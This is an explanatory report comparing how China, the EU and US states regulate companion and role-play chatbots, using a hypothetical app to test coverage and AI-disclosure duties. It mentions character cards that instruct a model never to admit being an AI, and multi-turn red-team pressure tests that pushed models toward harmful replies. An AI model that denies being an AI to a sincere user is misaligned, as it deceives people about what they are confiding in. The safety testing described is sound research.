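# Regulating companion and role-play AI in China, the European Union and the United States

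## Companion and role-play products and the rules now in force

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations, as a friend, partner or confidant. A role-play app lets users converse with AI characters, often written by other users, in a fictional setting. Replika is a well-known companion chatbot, and Character.AI is a well-known role-play app. The two overlap because users can also return to a fictional character for company. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) groups both under "role-play AI companions".

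China and the European Union now have rules in force that apply to these products, and twelve US states have passed laws about them. Similar worries prompted these rules. Users may become dependent on a character, minors may be exposed to sexual or violent fiction, and a chatbot may respond badly to a suicidal user. The last worry grew after bereaved American families went to court. The legal means differ considerably, but most of the duties concern a particular component of the product, such as the text that defines a character or the store of past chats.

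### How a character product works

Companion and role-play apps are built around a language model, a program that receives text and generates a continuation. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next. Each time the user writes, the app assembles a new block of text (the prompt), sends it to the model and displays what comes back. The same model can play a kindly schoolteacher or a serial killer, depending on the prompt.

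Much of that difference comes from the character card, a written description of the character. According to the user guide of Storychat, a role-play app, the field describing who the character is has the biggest effect on the model. The opening message, current scenario and sample dialogue also affect it, and a "lorebook" holds facts that enter the prompt only when a keyword comes up. The short bio that other users see while browsing has no effect, so a moderator who reads only the bio has not seen the text that shapes the character's replies.

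Research systems work similarly. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, includes a character's whole card word for word in every prompt for that character. The card includes rules for how the character reacts to particular events. The sample prompt in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) includes an instruction not to mention being an AI, which makes sense for fiction but is hard to reconcile with laws that require disclosure.

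A company can also train a character into the model. Deng and colleagues note that this gives more faithful characters but takes too much data and computation for apps where users make characters quickly. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the GameMind Lab of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes training a small model on dialogues with 25 characters from one fictional world while still supplying a card in a fixed template. The prompt also includes the player's nickname, gender and relationship to the character, so that a close friend gets a casual tone and a stranger a polite one. One stage of the training rewarded a reply only if it followed the formatting rules, kept its spoken part to 100 characters and avoided repeating earlier lines. None of these conditions covers content safety, so another part of the product has to provide it.

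Memory lets a chat become something like a relationship. Recent messages can go into the prompt unchanged, but many months of history will not fit. For a 14-day study of 102 users, Deng and colleagues built a platform modeled on Character.AI and gave each character long-term memory and retrieval, in which the software searches stored text for passages relevant to the new message and adds them to the prompt. With such a system, a character can bring up a quarrel from months ago, and the company holds a searchable record of things the user may have told nobody else.

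An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an output filter for companion AI that uses the conversation so far to label the latest reply as safe or assign it to one of 13 categories of harm, including sexual content, self-harm, and manipulation and control.

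Their tests suggest why the earlier conversation matters. The team had a second model play users who pushed ten language models towards harmful replies. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations ended up unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Of the seven-turn failures, 84% began after the first reply. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model from Alibaba. Because these are pressure tests, the rates don't indicate how often ordinary chats go wrong, but they do show that a provider who tests only first replies will miss most failures. The filter is far from reliable. It scored 68 out of 100 on macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, though a general-purpose filter scored only about 37.

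The last component is the catalogue, where users find characters. On some apps the company writes all the characters, but the Australian online safety regulator eSafety notes that anyone can create a chatbot on Character.AI and that its search page has filters for "not safe for work" material. Such a filter is a simple content gate, a technical or design barrier that controls which users can reach which characters or kinds of output.

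### How many people use them

Survey figures vary widely, mainly because pollsters count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots of some kind, one in ten use them for emotional support, and fewer use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, asked about companion apps specifically. In May 2026, 35% had tried one, but only 8% called themselves frequent users.

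The children's media group Common Sense Media surveyed US teenagers in April and May 2025, and 72% reported using AI companions. That figure includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as Character.AI and Replika, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives a breakdown by purpose, with 12% using companions for role play or imaginative scenarios and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for casual conversation, in a survey from September and October 2025. A tenth to a fifth is probably a better estimate of companion-like use among American teenagers than 72%.

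Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the children who use any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of everyone surveyed. Among chatbot users, 17% had seen or read chatbot content that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of that group told a trusted adult.

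Character.AI had more than 28 million monthly users in mid-2024, according to Deng and colleagues. By November 2025 its website drew about 184 million visits a month, including repeat visits, according to Similarweb data cited by Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. That same month the company ended open-ended chat for users under 18 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, introduced age checks. The 2025 teenage surveys therefore describe a market that has since changed, and none of them covers China or the EU.

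### What kind of law each system relies on

China relies on administrative measures, binding rules that government agencies issue under broader statutes. The general rules for generative AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued together. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but separate state rules on literary and artistic creation take precedence. A company that offers such a service bears a content producer's responsibility for what the model generates. It must keep out prohibited content, including pornography and violence, and must stop and report any illegal content it finds. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their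 algorithms. The regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against services that reach China from abroad.

The 2023 measures already required providers to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on generative AI or addicted to it. Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026) calls that provision vague and notes that no enforcement followed. The Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services (the Anthropomorphic AI Measures), which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026, add specific duties on emotional dependence, minors, elderly users and safety assessment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that they supplement the older rules without replacing them, so a companion provider must comply with both, as well as with earlier regulations on recommendation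 algorithms and synthetic media. Much of the working detail may come later, in technical standards, as it did with the 2023 measures. In that case, a standards committee set out the tests for training data and outputs several months after the agencies issued the rules.

The EU regulates companion products through general laws. Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one. Under the Act, a provider puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) announced the non-binding Article 50 Guidelines on 20 July. Three older bodies of law also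 apply. The General Data Protection Regulation governs stored chats, which can easily reveal details of a user's health or sex life. The Digital Services Act governs platforms that publish what users upload, including public catalogues of user-written characters, but it is less clear whether it covers the model's replies in a private chat. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices, which could include a character that pleads with a user not to cancel a subscription.

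In the United States, the main instruments are the state companion laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve by September 2026. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming users and directing them to help. Ten add protections for minors. State attorneys general enforce many of these laws, and California also lets injured users sue. Private plaintiffs and attorneys general can also use ordinary liability and consumer-protection law, whether or not a state has a companion law. Congress had enacted no federal companion statute by August 2026, and none appears to have followed. That month, a Senate committee advanced a package touching on chatbots that conflicted with a House bill, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google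 Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. More state laws are likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year.

Singer and Sheehan write that the Chinese draft relies on central oversight and prescribed interventions, while California's law leaves companies some latitude but exposes them to damages. They also note that nobody has tested either model at scale. That is still a fair description, since the Chinese measures are less than five months old and nine of the twelve state laws have not yet taken effect.

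| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Key date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Algorithm Recommendation Regulation | 1 March 2022 | In force |
| China | Deep Synthesis Regulation (synthetic media) | 10 January 2023 | In force |
| China | Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | In force |
| China | Anthropomorphic AI Measures | 15 July 2026 | In force |
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation | 25 May 2018 | In force |
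| EU | Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | In force |
| EU | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | In force; since 2 December its duty to mark AI-generated content also covers systems on the market before August |
| EU | Article 50 Guidelines | 20 July 2026 | Published, non-binding |
| US | New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | In force |
| US | California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
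| US | Hawaii SB 3001 | 2026 | In force |
| US | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington companion laws | 2027 | Passed, not yet in effect |
| US | Federal companion statute | None | Bills only |

### A hypothetical app: Hollowmere

Hollowmere is a fictional role-play app from a fictional company, used here only to apply all three legal systems to the same facts.

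The company has 120 employees, too many for the Digital Services Act's exemption for small firms. It licenses its language models from other developers and sells the app under its own name. A subsidiary in China runs the Chinese version, which has 150,000 monthly users. The app is also available throughout the EU and the United States. Users write nearly all the characters by filling in a card much like Storychat's. The app remembers past chats and filters each reply. Most users are adults, but some are minors. Hollowmere's only record of a user's age is the birth date typed at sign-up, and some of the minors have typed a false one.

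One of its most popular characters, created by an adult user, is a vampire in a violent horror story. He hunts the people of a snowbound town, describes their wounds at length and threatens the user's own character. His card contains nothing sexual, but it instructs the model never to break character or admit to being an AI. Many users come for the horror and leave when the story ends. Others have talked to him every night for months, as much about their own lives as about the town, and a few treat him as a lover.

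## Deciding whether a product is covered

China, the EU and California have no separate legal category for role-play apps, so Hollowmere has to check its product against definitions that lawmakers wrote for other purposes. The definitions in China and California depend on a lasting emotional or social relationship, while the EU's covers any direct exchange between a person and an AI system. The EU definition covers far more products but triggers only a duty to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. A service that meets the Chinese definition has many duties, including providing a mode for minors and carrying out safety assessments, so whether a product is covered matters more in China than in the EU.

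### China: continuing emotional interaction

In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures applies to AI services that simulate a natural person's personality traits, patterns of thought and style of communication. The service must also provide continuing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support, through text, images, audio or video. The provider must offer it to the public in mainland China. Latham & Watkins infers that the Measures probably do not cover services for a company's internal use or for research and development.

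The same article excludes customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where these involve no continuing emotional interaction. An AI language tutor that comforts a lonely pupil every evening could therefore still fall under the Measures.

The December 2025 draft was broader than the final text. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Article 2 required emotional interaction but not continuing interaction, and listed no exclusions. Geopolitechs found it unclear whether general text chatbots would qualify. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thought the draft could be read as covering either companions alone or virtually all chatbots. The final text mostly rules out the broader reading. Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王, 2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*,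 a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, treat continuity as the dividing line, so the rules cover long-term emotional companionship but not a one-off exchange with a customer service bot.

"Emotional interaction" still has no definition. Dong and Wang (董, 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the term as vague and suggest four signs that regulators could look for: the system holds many rounds of conversation with the same user, adapts to that user's history, offers comfort or companionship beyond completing a task, and exists mainly to build something like a human relationship. A service need not show all four.

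Hollowmere has the first two because its characters remember past chats, and the third because users talk to the vampire every night about their own lives. The company could argue that a monster who threatens people offers neither care nor support, but that argument looks weak. Article 2 gives care, companionship and support only as examples, and some users plainly come to the vampire for company.

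Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover services run from abroad. Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to, since the text does not mention offshore providers, while the 2023 generative AI measures expressly apply to foreign providers. Jia and Long (贾, 龙, 2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, argue that the draft could cover such services because it did not limit providers to entities in China, and a company can serve the public in China from abroad. The final text kept the reference to the public in China, so their reading remains possible.

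The dispute has limited practical effect, because a foreign companion service not covered by the newer Measures still falls under the 2023 Measures. But it matters for duties found only in the newer Measures, such as the ban on offering virtual partners to minors. Hollowmere cannot use the argument for its Chinese version, because a subsidiary runs it inside China. Geopolitechs read the draft as excluding Chinese companies that build companion apps only for users overseas.

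### The EU: any direct interaction with an AI system

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) break the scope of Article 50(1) of the AI Act into four elements: the product must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons. Article 50(1) does not mention emotions or relationships.

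The first element excludes simple automation such as an out-of-office email. Interaction means a conversational or responsive two-way exchange, and a single prompt and reply are enough. The exchange is direct when the system itself responds, usually in real time or close to it. The duty does not apply when a support agent uses AI to help her write to a customer, because the customer is dealing with the agent. The last element excludes systems that only exchange data with other machines.

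The Commission names AI companions among its examples of systems in scope, along with robotic companion pets and virtual reality avatars. Hollowmere meets all four elements, whether or not users return after their first chat. A provider need not tell users they are interacting with AI where this is obvious, though the Commission reads that exception narrowly.

The Act applies to any provider that places its system on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. It also applies to foreign providers when people in the EU use the system's output. The European Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself bind a foreign provider that has not put its system on the EU market. An American companion app that blocks European users would therefore probably not be covered just because one of them got in through a VPN. Hollowmere cannot rely on this exception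 because it offers its app throughout the EU.

AI companions covered by Article 50 of the AI Act could later face heavier duties. The Act does not automatically treat consumer companions as high-risk systems, which must pass strict checks before sale. But in April 2026, Duan and colleagues reported that members of the European Parliament were pushing to add AI companions to that category.

### The United States: capability in California, conversation elsewhere

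To be covered by California's SB 243, an AI system must have a natural-language interface and give adaptive, human-like responses. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

Because the definition uses the word "capable", a provider can't avoid coverage by marketing its chatbot for something else or by showing that most users never treat it as a friend. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that the definition may therefore cover general assistants.

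The law excludes bots used only for customer service, a company's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The word "only" narrows this exclusion considerably, because people use the popular assistants for many things. In their survey of foreign law, Dong and Wang describe two further exclusions, one for a bot inside a video game that keeps to game topics and avoids high-risk subjects, and another for a voice assistant in a consumer device that neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to provoke an emotional response.

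New York's definition more closely describes how companion products work. According to Dong and Wang, it is based on personalised memory, unprompted emotional engagement and sustained dialogue. The state exempts customer service systems, productivity and research tools, and systems that businesses use internally.

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use much broader language. Tobey and colleagues found that they cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. The bot does not have to be capable of sustaining a relationship. Almost any modern chatbot meets this description, so in these states, who has duties depends largely on the exceptions. All twelve state laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions, such as a limited video game feature. In Congress, the GUARD Act, a bill on minors'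 use of AI companions, would add another definition.

A company can fall under a state's law without being based there. California's duties apply to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and Hollowmere does that regardless of where its offices are.

### The dispute over exemptions

Even when definitions are this broad, a single exemption can exclude a very large product. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. All the bills except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service. Transformer noted that this could spare companies such as Google and Meta. A standalone app like Hollowmere would not qualify, even if its characters behaved the same way as a chatbot inside a social network.

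In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the tech industry had contributed heavily to many of the state bills. Some had already become law, with language that will exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. NPR attributes much of this drafting to Google.

Some of Google's involvement was public. It supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. Google did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and the company's role in the legislation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google among its members, said he had not seen any model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech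 Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that lobbyists supply full bill text and then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support.

Bagchi accepts that Google works with legislators on particular provisions. The two sides disagree over whether companies supplied whole bills and whether the result is too weak. Similar wording in six states suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote the first draft.

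There is also disagreement about the strictness of SB 243, the model for several of these bills. Consumer advocates regard it as friendly to industry, according to NPR. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns businesses that it may be too broad. Both could be right, since a law can cover many products and still impose few requirements on each.

The March bills are a poor guide to the enacted laws. Hawaii's bill contained the exemption for embedded chatbots, but according to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's enacted law is the only one without exceptions for business uses or narrow functions. Arizona is not among the twelve states with a law. Before relying on an exemption in a bill, a provider has to check that the enacted law includes it.

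### Who answers for a character that a user wrote

An adult user wrote the vampire's character card, another company supplied the language model, and Hollowmere runs the app. In all three legal systems, the companion-specific duties fall mainly on Hollowmere.

This is clearest in California, where an operator is whoever makes the platform available, regardless of who wrote the characters. Legislators knew that users write characters, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that people can choose prebuilt personas or create their own. The vampire's author is not an operator because they don't make a platform available. The model supplier isn't one either, unless it also runs a companion service.

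In the EU, Hollowmere is the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, even though it licenses the model from a supplier. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so a supplier that delivers only the model has no duty under Article 50(1). The European Commission still encourages such suppliers to build in transparency features.

The author is not a deployer if he writes characters purely for his own enjoyment. Regular income from them would make his activity professional, but the duty to inform users still wouldn't shift to him, because Article 50(1) places it on providers. As an example of how a company can become a provider, the European Commission describes one that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and then launches it under its own name. Writing a card inside Hollowmere's app involves much less than that.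 A writer who built a separate vampire app under her own brand would be much closer to being a provider.

Hollowmere can't present itself as a mere host either. The European Commission does not treat platforms as deployers when they only pass on AI content that others have made, but Hollowmere's own system generates the vampire's replies while the user waits.

Chinese law is less clear about who is covered. The Anthropomorphic AI Measures put nearly all their duties on "providers" but never define the word. The draft defined providers as organisations or individuals that use AI to provide anthropomorphic interactive services, but the agencies deleted that definition from the final text. Dong and Wang think this leaves unclear whether a company that supplies only a model or a programming interface is a provider. One article of the Measures sets rules for providers that train models, which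 might suggest that such a company is covered.

They propose basing a supplier's responsibility on what it knows and controls. A company that sells a general model without knowing how customers use it would be responsible for its training data and basic security, but not directly for a companion app built on it. If a supplier knew or should have known about a risky use and carried on without reasonable limits, it would have a duty of care. This division is sensible, but it is still only a proposal, so Hollowmere's supplier cannot rely on it.

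Hollowmere's Chinese subsidiary offers the service directly to users, so it would be a provider on any reading, whether or not the supplier is one too. App stores have a smaller role, but they must check an app's safety assessment and filings.

The Measures place no duties of their own on character authors. That could change for characters with a visible digital body. Duan and colleagues describe a separate draft on "digital virtual humans", published in April 2026, that distinguishes technical suppliers, service providers, service users and the platforms that distribute the results. It would make service users share the provider's duties to disclose the character's artificial identity, review content and respond to emergencies. The draft would probably place no duties on the vampire's author, because the vampire exists only as text.

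### Five products under the three systems

Applied to five common types of product, the definitions lead to these results:

| Product | China: Anthropomorphic AI Measures | EU: Article 50(1) | California: SB 243 | Five states with broader wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner app | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Role-play catalogue with memory | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
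| General assistant asked to play a character | Usually outside, unless emotional interaction continues | In scope | Disputed | In scope unless an exception applies |
| Character in a single-player game | Depends on the relationship; no game exception | In scope, but often no duty to inform | Outside if it keeps to safe game topics | Outside if it fits the state's exception |
| Open model run locally for private use | Outside | Outside for the user; the maker of a complete chat program has duties | Probably outside | Probably outside |

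Lawmakers had the virtual partner app in mind, and it is clearly covered. Whether a role-play catalogue is covered depends more on its design. If Hollowmere deleted every chat when the user closed it, the company could argue in China and California that its characters sustain no relationship. That argument would fail in the EU, where one exchange is enough for the rules to apply. The company would also have difficulty arguing in California that Hollowmere is a video game, because its vampire character will discuss a user's divorce as readily as the snowbound town.

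General assistants probably matter most because so many people use them. If someone in China asks an assistant to play a detective for an evening, that looks like a brief diversion from an excluded service, and only the 2023 measures would apply. If the assistant remembers the detective and the user returns to him for comfort every night, the exclusion no longer fits. The Measures don't specify how many users must behave this way before the whole service comes into scope, so the operator of a popular assistant has a difficult judgement to make. In California, the same operator has to consider what the assistant could do for a user, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

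The three jurisdictions differ most on game characters. The European Commission gives the single-player game as an example of obvious AI, provided the game makes clear to all users, including vulnerable ones, that no other person can take part. In California, coverage depends on whether the character keeps to safe game topics. The Chinese Measures have no exception for games, so coverage depends on whether the character offers emotional interaction. A shopkeeper who sells swords does not, so he is outside the Measures, but a romance game's boyfriend who remembers the player may well be covered. Dong and Wang propose excluding characters that are limited to plot and gameplay and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm, which would bring China close to California.

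A person who downloads an open model and runs it privately on their own computer does not offer a service to the public in China or make a platform available in California. The 2023 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China also exclude companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. In the EU, the private user is not a deployer, and the model by itself is not an AI system.

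A developer who packages a model as a finished companion program and gives it away under an open-source licence must still design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, because the AI Act's open-source exemption does not extend to Article 50. If the developer also puts the companion online for anyone to use, the Chinese and Californian definitions can apply as well, even if the service is free and the developer works alone.

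## Telling users that the character is an AI

Hollowmere can't let the vampire's character card prevent the chatbot from disclosing that it is an AI. The EU, China and the twelve US state companion laws all require some form of notice, but they differ on when it must appear, how often the app must repeat it and whether a character may contradict it.

### The first notice

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, users must receive the notice no later than their first interaction. The European Commission lets providers choose the technique, such as a banner, a spoken sentence or an opening message, as long as the notice is distinct from the surrounding content and explicitly tells people that the other party is not human. The first condition is awkward for a role-play app, because an opening message in a vampire character's voice looks like part of the story.

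Paragraph 38 of the Article 50 Guidelines lists notices that are insufficient on their own. These include a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that users can't perceive, and vague words like "assistant". A general statement that a website uses AI is also insufficient, because users can't tell from it which conversations are with a machine. So is "This system uses LLMs", which names a technology without explaining what it means for the user. A footer reading "powered by large language models" would therefore not be enough for Hollowmere.

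Because minors use the app, the notice must also be easy for a child to understand. The Commission recommends placing it near the box where users type and suggests combining a first message with a permanent badge.

The Guidelines are less clear about returning users. One paragraph says a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction is enough in most cases, while another calls for at least one at the start of an interactive session. The difference hardly matters for companion chatbots, because paragraph 40 says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments or become dependent, as with AI companions. It applies the same reasoning to children and to long, immersive conversations with people in distress, but doesn't specify how often the reminders should appear.

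Paragraph 40 also requires disclosure whenever a user asks about the system's nature or the conversation suggests that the user is confused about it. Reminders on a timer can't meet this requirement, so the app has to base these disclosures on what the user writes.

The Guidelines have less legal weight than their detail suggests. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and on 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Guidelines become applicable only on formal adoption, which was to follow once all the translations were ready. In August, the Commission's page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, did not mention formal adoption, so it remains unconfirmed.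 Article 50 applies whether or not the Guidelines have been adopted.

Hollowmere has little other guidance. The EU's code of practice for marking and labelling AI content doesn't cover Article 50(1). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves providers to choose their own measures under that paragraph, taking the Guidelines into account.

### When the AI is obvious

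The exception for obvious AI applies if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would recognise that they are interacting with an AI. Someone who picks a vampire from a list of AI characters presumably knows that the vampire is an AI, so Hollowmere might hope to rely on this exception.

The European Commission makes it difficult for a provider to claim that its character is obviously an AI. The provider must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market. It must then consider whether an average member of that audience would have almost no doubt that they are talking to an AI. If the audience includes children or elderly people, the provider must assume less awareness. It isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist. A human profile picture, a natural voice or highly personal conversation also makes the AI less obvious.

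A realistic avatar in virtual reality may fail this test even though a single-player game character passes, because users could easily think another person is controlling the avatar. Whether a human could plausibly be controlling the character matters more than the quality of the graphics.

Hollowmere would probably not qualify for the exception. It is open to the public, some of its users are children, and its characters write fluent, personal replies. Each character in the catalogue also has a human author, and a newcomer might think that the author is answering. Even a provider that qualifies for the exception may have to tell consumers before they subscribe that the service runs on AI, because EU consumer law requires traders to disclose a product's main characteristics.

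### Reminders during long conversations

China and the three US states compared here require reminders at fixed intervals, but for different purposes. Article 18 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires three messages. The provider must tell users that they are interacting with an AI service and not a natural person. If it finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must warn the user prominently, for instance with a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to watch the time, though this reminder doesn't have to mention AI.

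New York's statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule applies even when the companion is obviously an AI. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would have required set wording, including a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals of at least 16 points if written. The enacted statute lets operators choose the wording.

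California requires less for adults. Under SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test and suggests giving notice anyway, because users can sue. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must remind the user that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

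The July 2025 version of California's *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025) was stricter than the final law. It required a disclosure to every user before an interaction and every three hours after that. The final law kept the timed reminder only for known minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor signed child-protection bills that add limits on chatbot sessions.

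Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, is stricter on this point than California's or Oregon's. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it requires a notice to all users at the start and at least every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) also ranks Washington's requirements as more prescriptive than those of the other two states.

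| Where and for whom | At the start | During continuous use | When the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI notice | Reminder about time after every two hours; AI warning on signs of dependence | No specific rule in Article 18 |
| EU | AI notice unless obvious | Periodic reminders likely for companions; no fixed interval | System must disclose |
| New York | Notice, at most once a day | At least every three hours | No specific rule in the notice section |
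| California, adults | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | No timed reminder under SB 243 | No specific rule |
| California, known minors | AI notice | AI and break reminder at least every three hours | No specific rule |
| Washington, adults | AI notice | At least every three hours | Reasonable measures against claiming to be human |
| Washington, known minors or products directed to them | AI notice | At least every hour | Same as for adults |

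Someone who talks to the vampire for 50 minutes every night may become deeply attached without ever triggering these two- or three-hour timers. New York's notice at the start would reach that person every day, but an adult in California might see nothing. China's dependence warning and the EU's context-based reminders could also reach such users if the app can recognise the signs. The New York and California provisions don't define how long a pause must last to end a continuing interaction. An operator that restarts the clock whenever a user puts the phone down for five minutes would send very few reminders.

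### When a character claims to be human

Users may ask a character whether it is human as part of a story or because they sincerely want to know who is replying, and the two questions can use almost the same words. For example, a user playing a frightened traveller might ask a stranger at an inn whether he is human. The stranger answers, "As human as you are," and the user knows that software wrote the line. Another user, after months of nightly conversation with a vampire character, might write that he is thinking of leaving his wife and needs to know whether a real person is writing the replies.

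The EU does not ban the stranger's line outright. Article 50(1) is meant to prevent people from being misled about what they are dealing with, and the first user isn't misled. But the European Commission calls for disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature, with no exception for fiction. A cautious provider could let the stranger answer in character while the app displays a short notice outside the story. The second user needs to be told directly that he is talking to an AI.

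Washington's rule is harder to reconcile with fiction. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when asked, and from otherwise contradicting the notice. The Washington State Legislature's earlier draft, *SHB 2225*, required operators to prevent such claims. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) added "reasonable measures", and Mayer Brown reports the same wording in the enacted law. The change helps an operator whose model occasionally claims to be human despite those measures. It doesn't clearly permit a character to make that claim as part of a story, so the stranger's line is a legal risk in Washington even if nobody believes it.

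Tobey and colleagues found that several other states have a similar requirement only for minors. The New York and California provisions don't expressly ban a character from claiming to be human. But California requires notice when a reasonable person would be misled, which is more likely if the character insists it is human. In China, a character that denies being an AI would undermine the notice that Article 18 requires.

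If a user sincerely asks a vampire character whether he is human, he can truthfully say no, then explain that he died in 1740. He hasn't claimed to be human, but the user still hasn't learned that he is an AI, and his reply contradicts the part of Washington's notice that describes the chatbot as artificially generated. A filter that only searches for the words "I am human" would miss this reply.

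Hollowmere therefore needs a rule that overrides every character card. The rule should block any instruction to deny being an AI and require the app to answer sincere questions about this outside the story. Signs that a question is sincere include mentions of the app, the user's real life or a decision that depends on the answer. The software will sometimes misclassify questions, so it should also step outside the story when the signs are unclear. This may interrupt the story for a few seconds unnecessarily, but failing to answer a sincere question could leave someone believing that a person loves them.

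### Whether reminders help

Many companion users know that they are talking to software, whereas the case for repeating the notice assumes that people forget this or stop believing it. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 in a Reddit community for Replika users. They found emotional dependence that resembled dependence between people, and some users felt that they had to look after the chatbot's needs. These users belonged to a forum about a chatbot app, so a notice that Replika is an AI would have told them little. The posts can't show how common such dependence is, because users chose whether to post.

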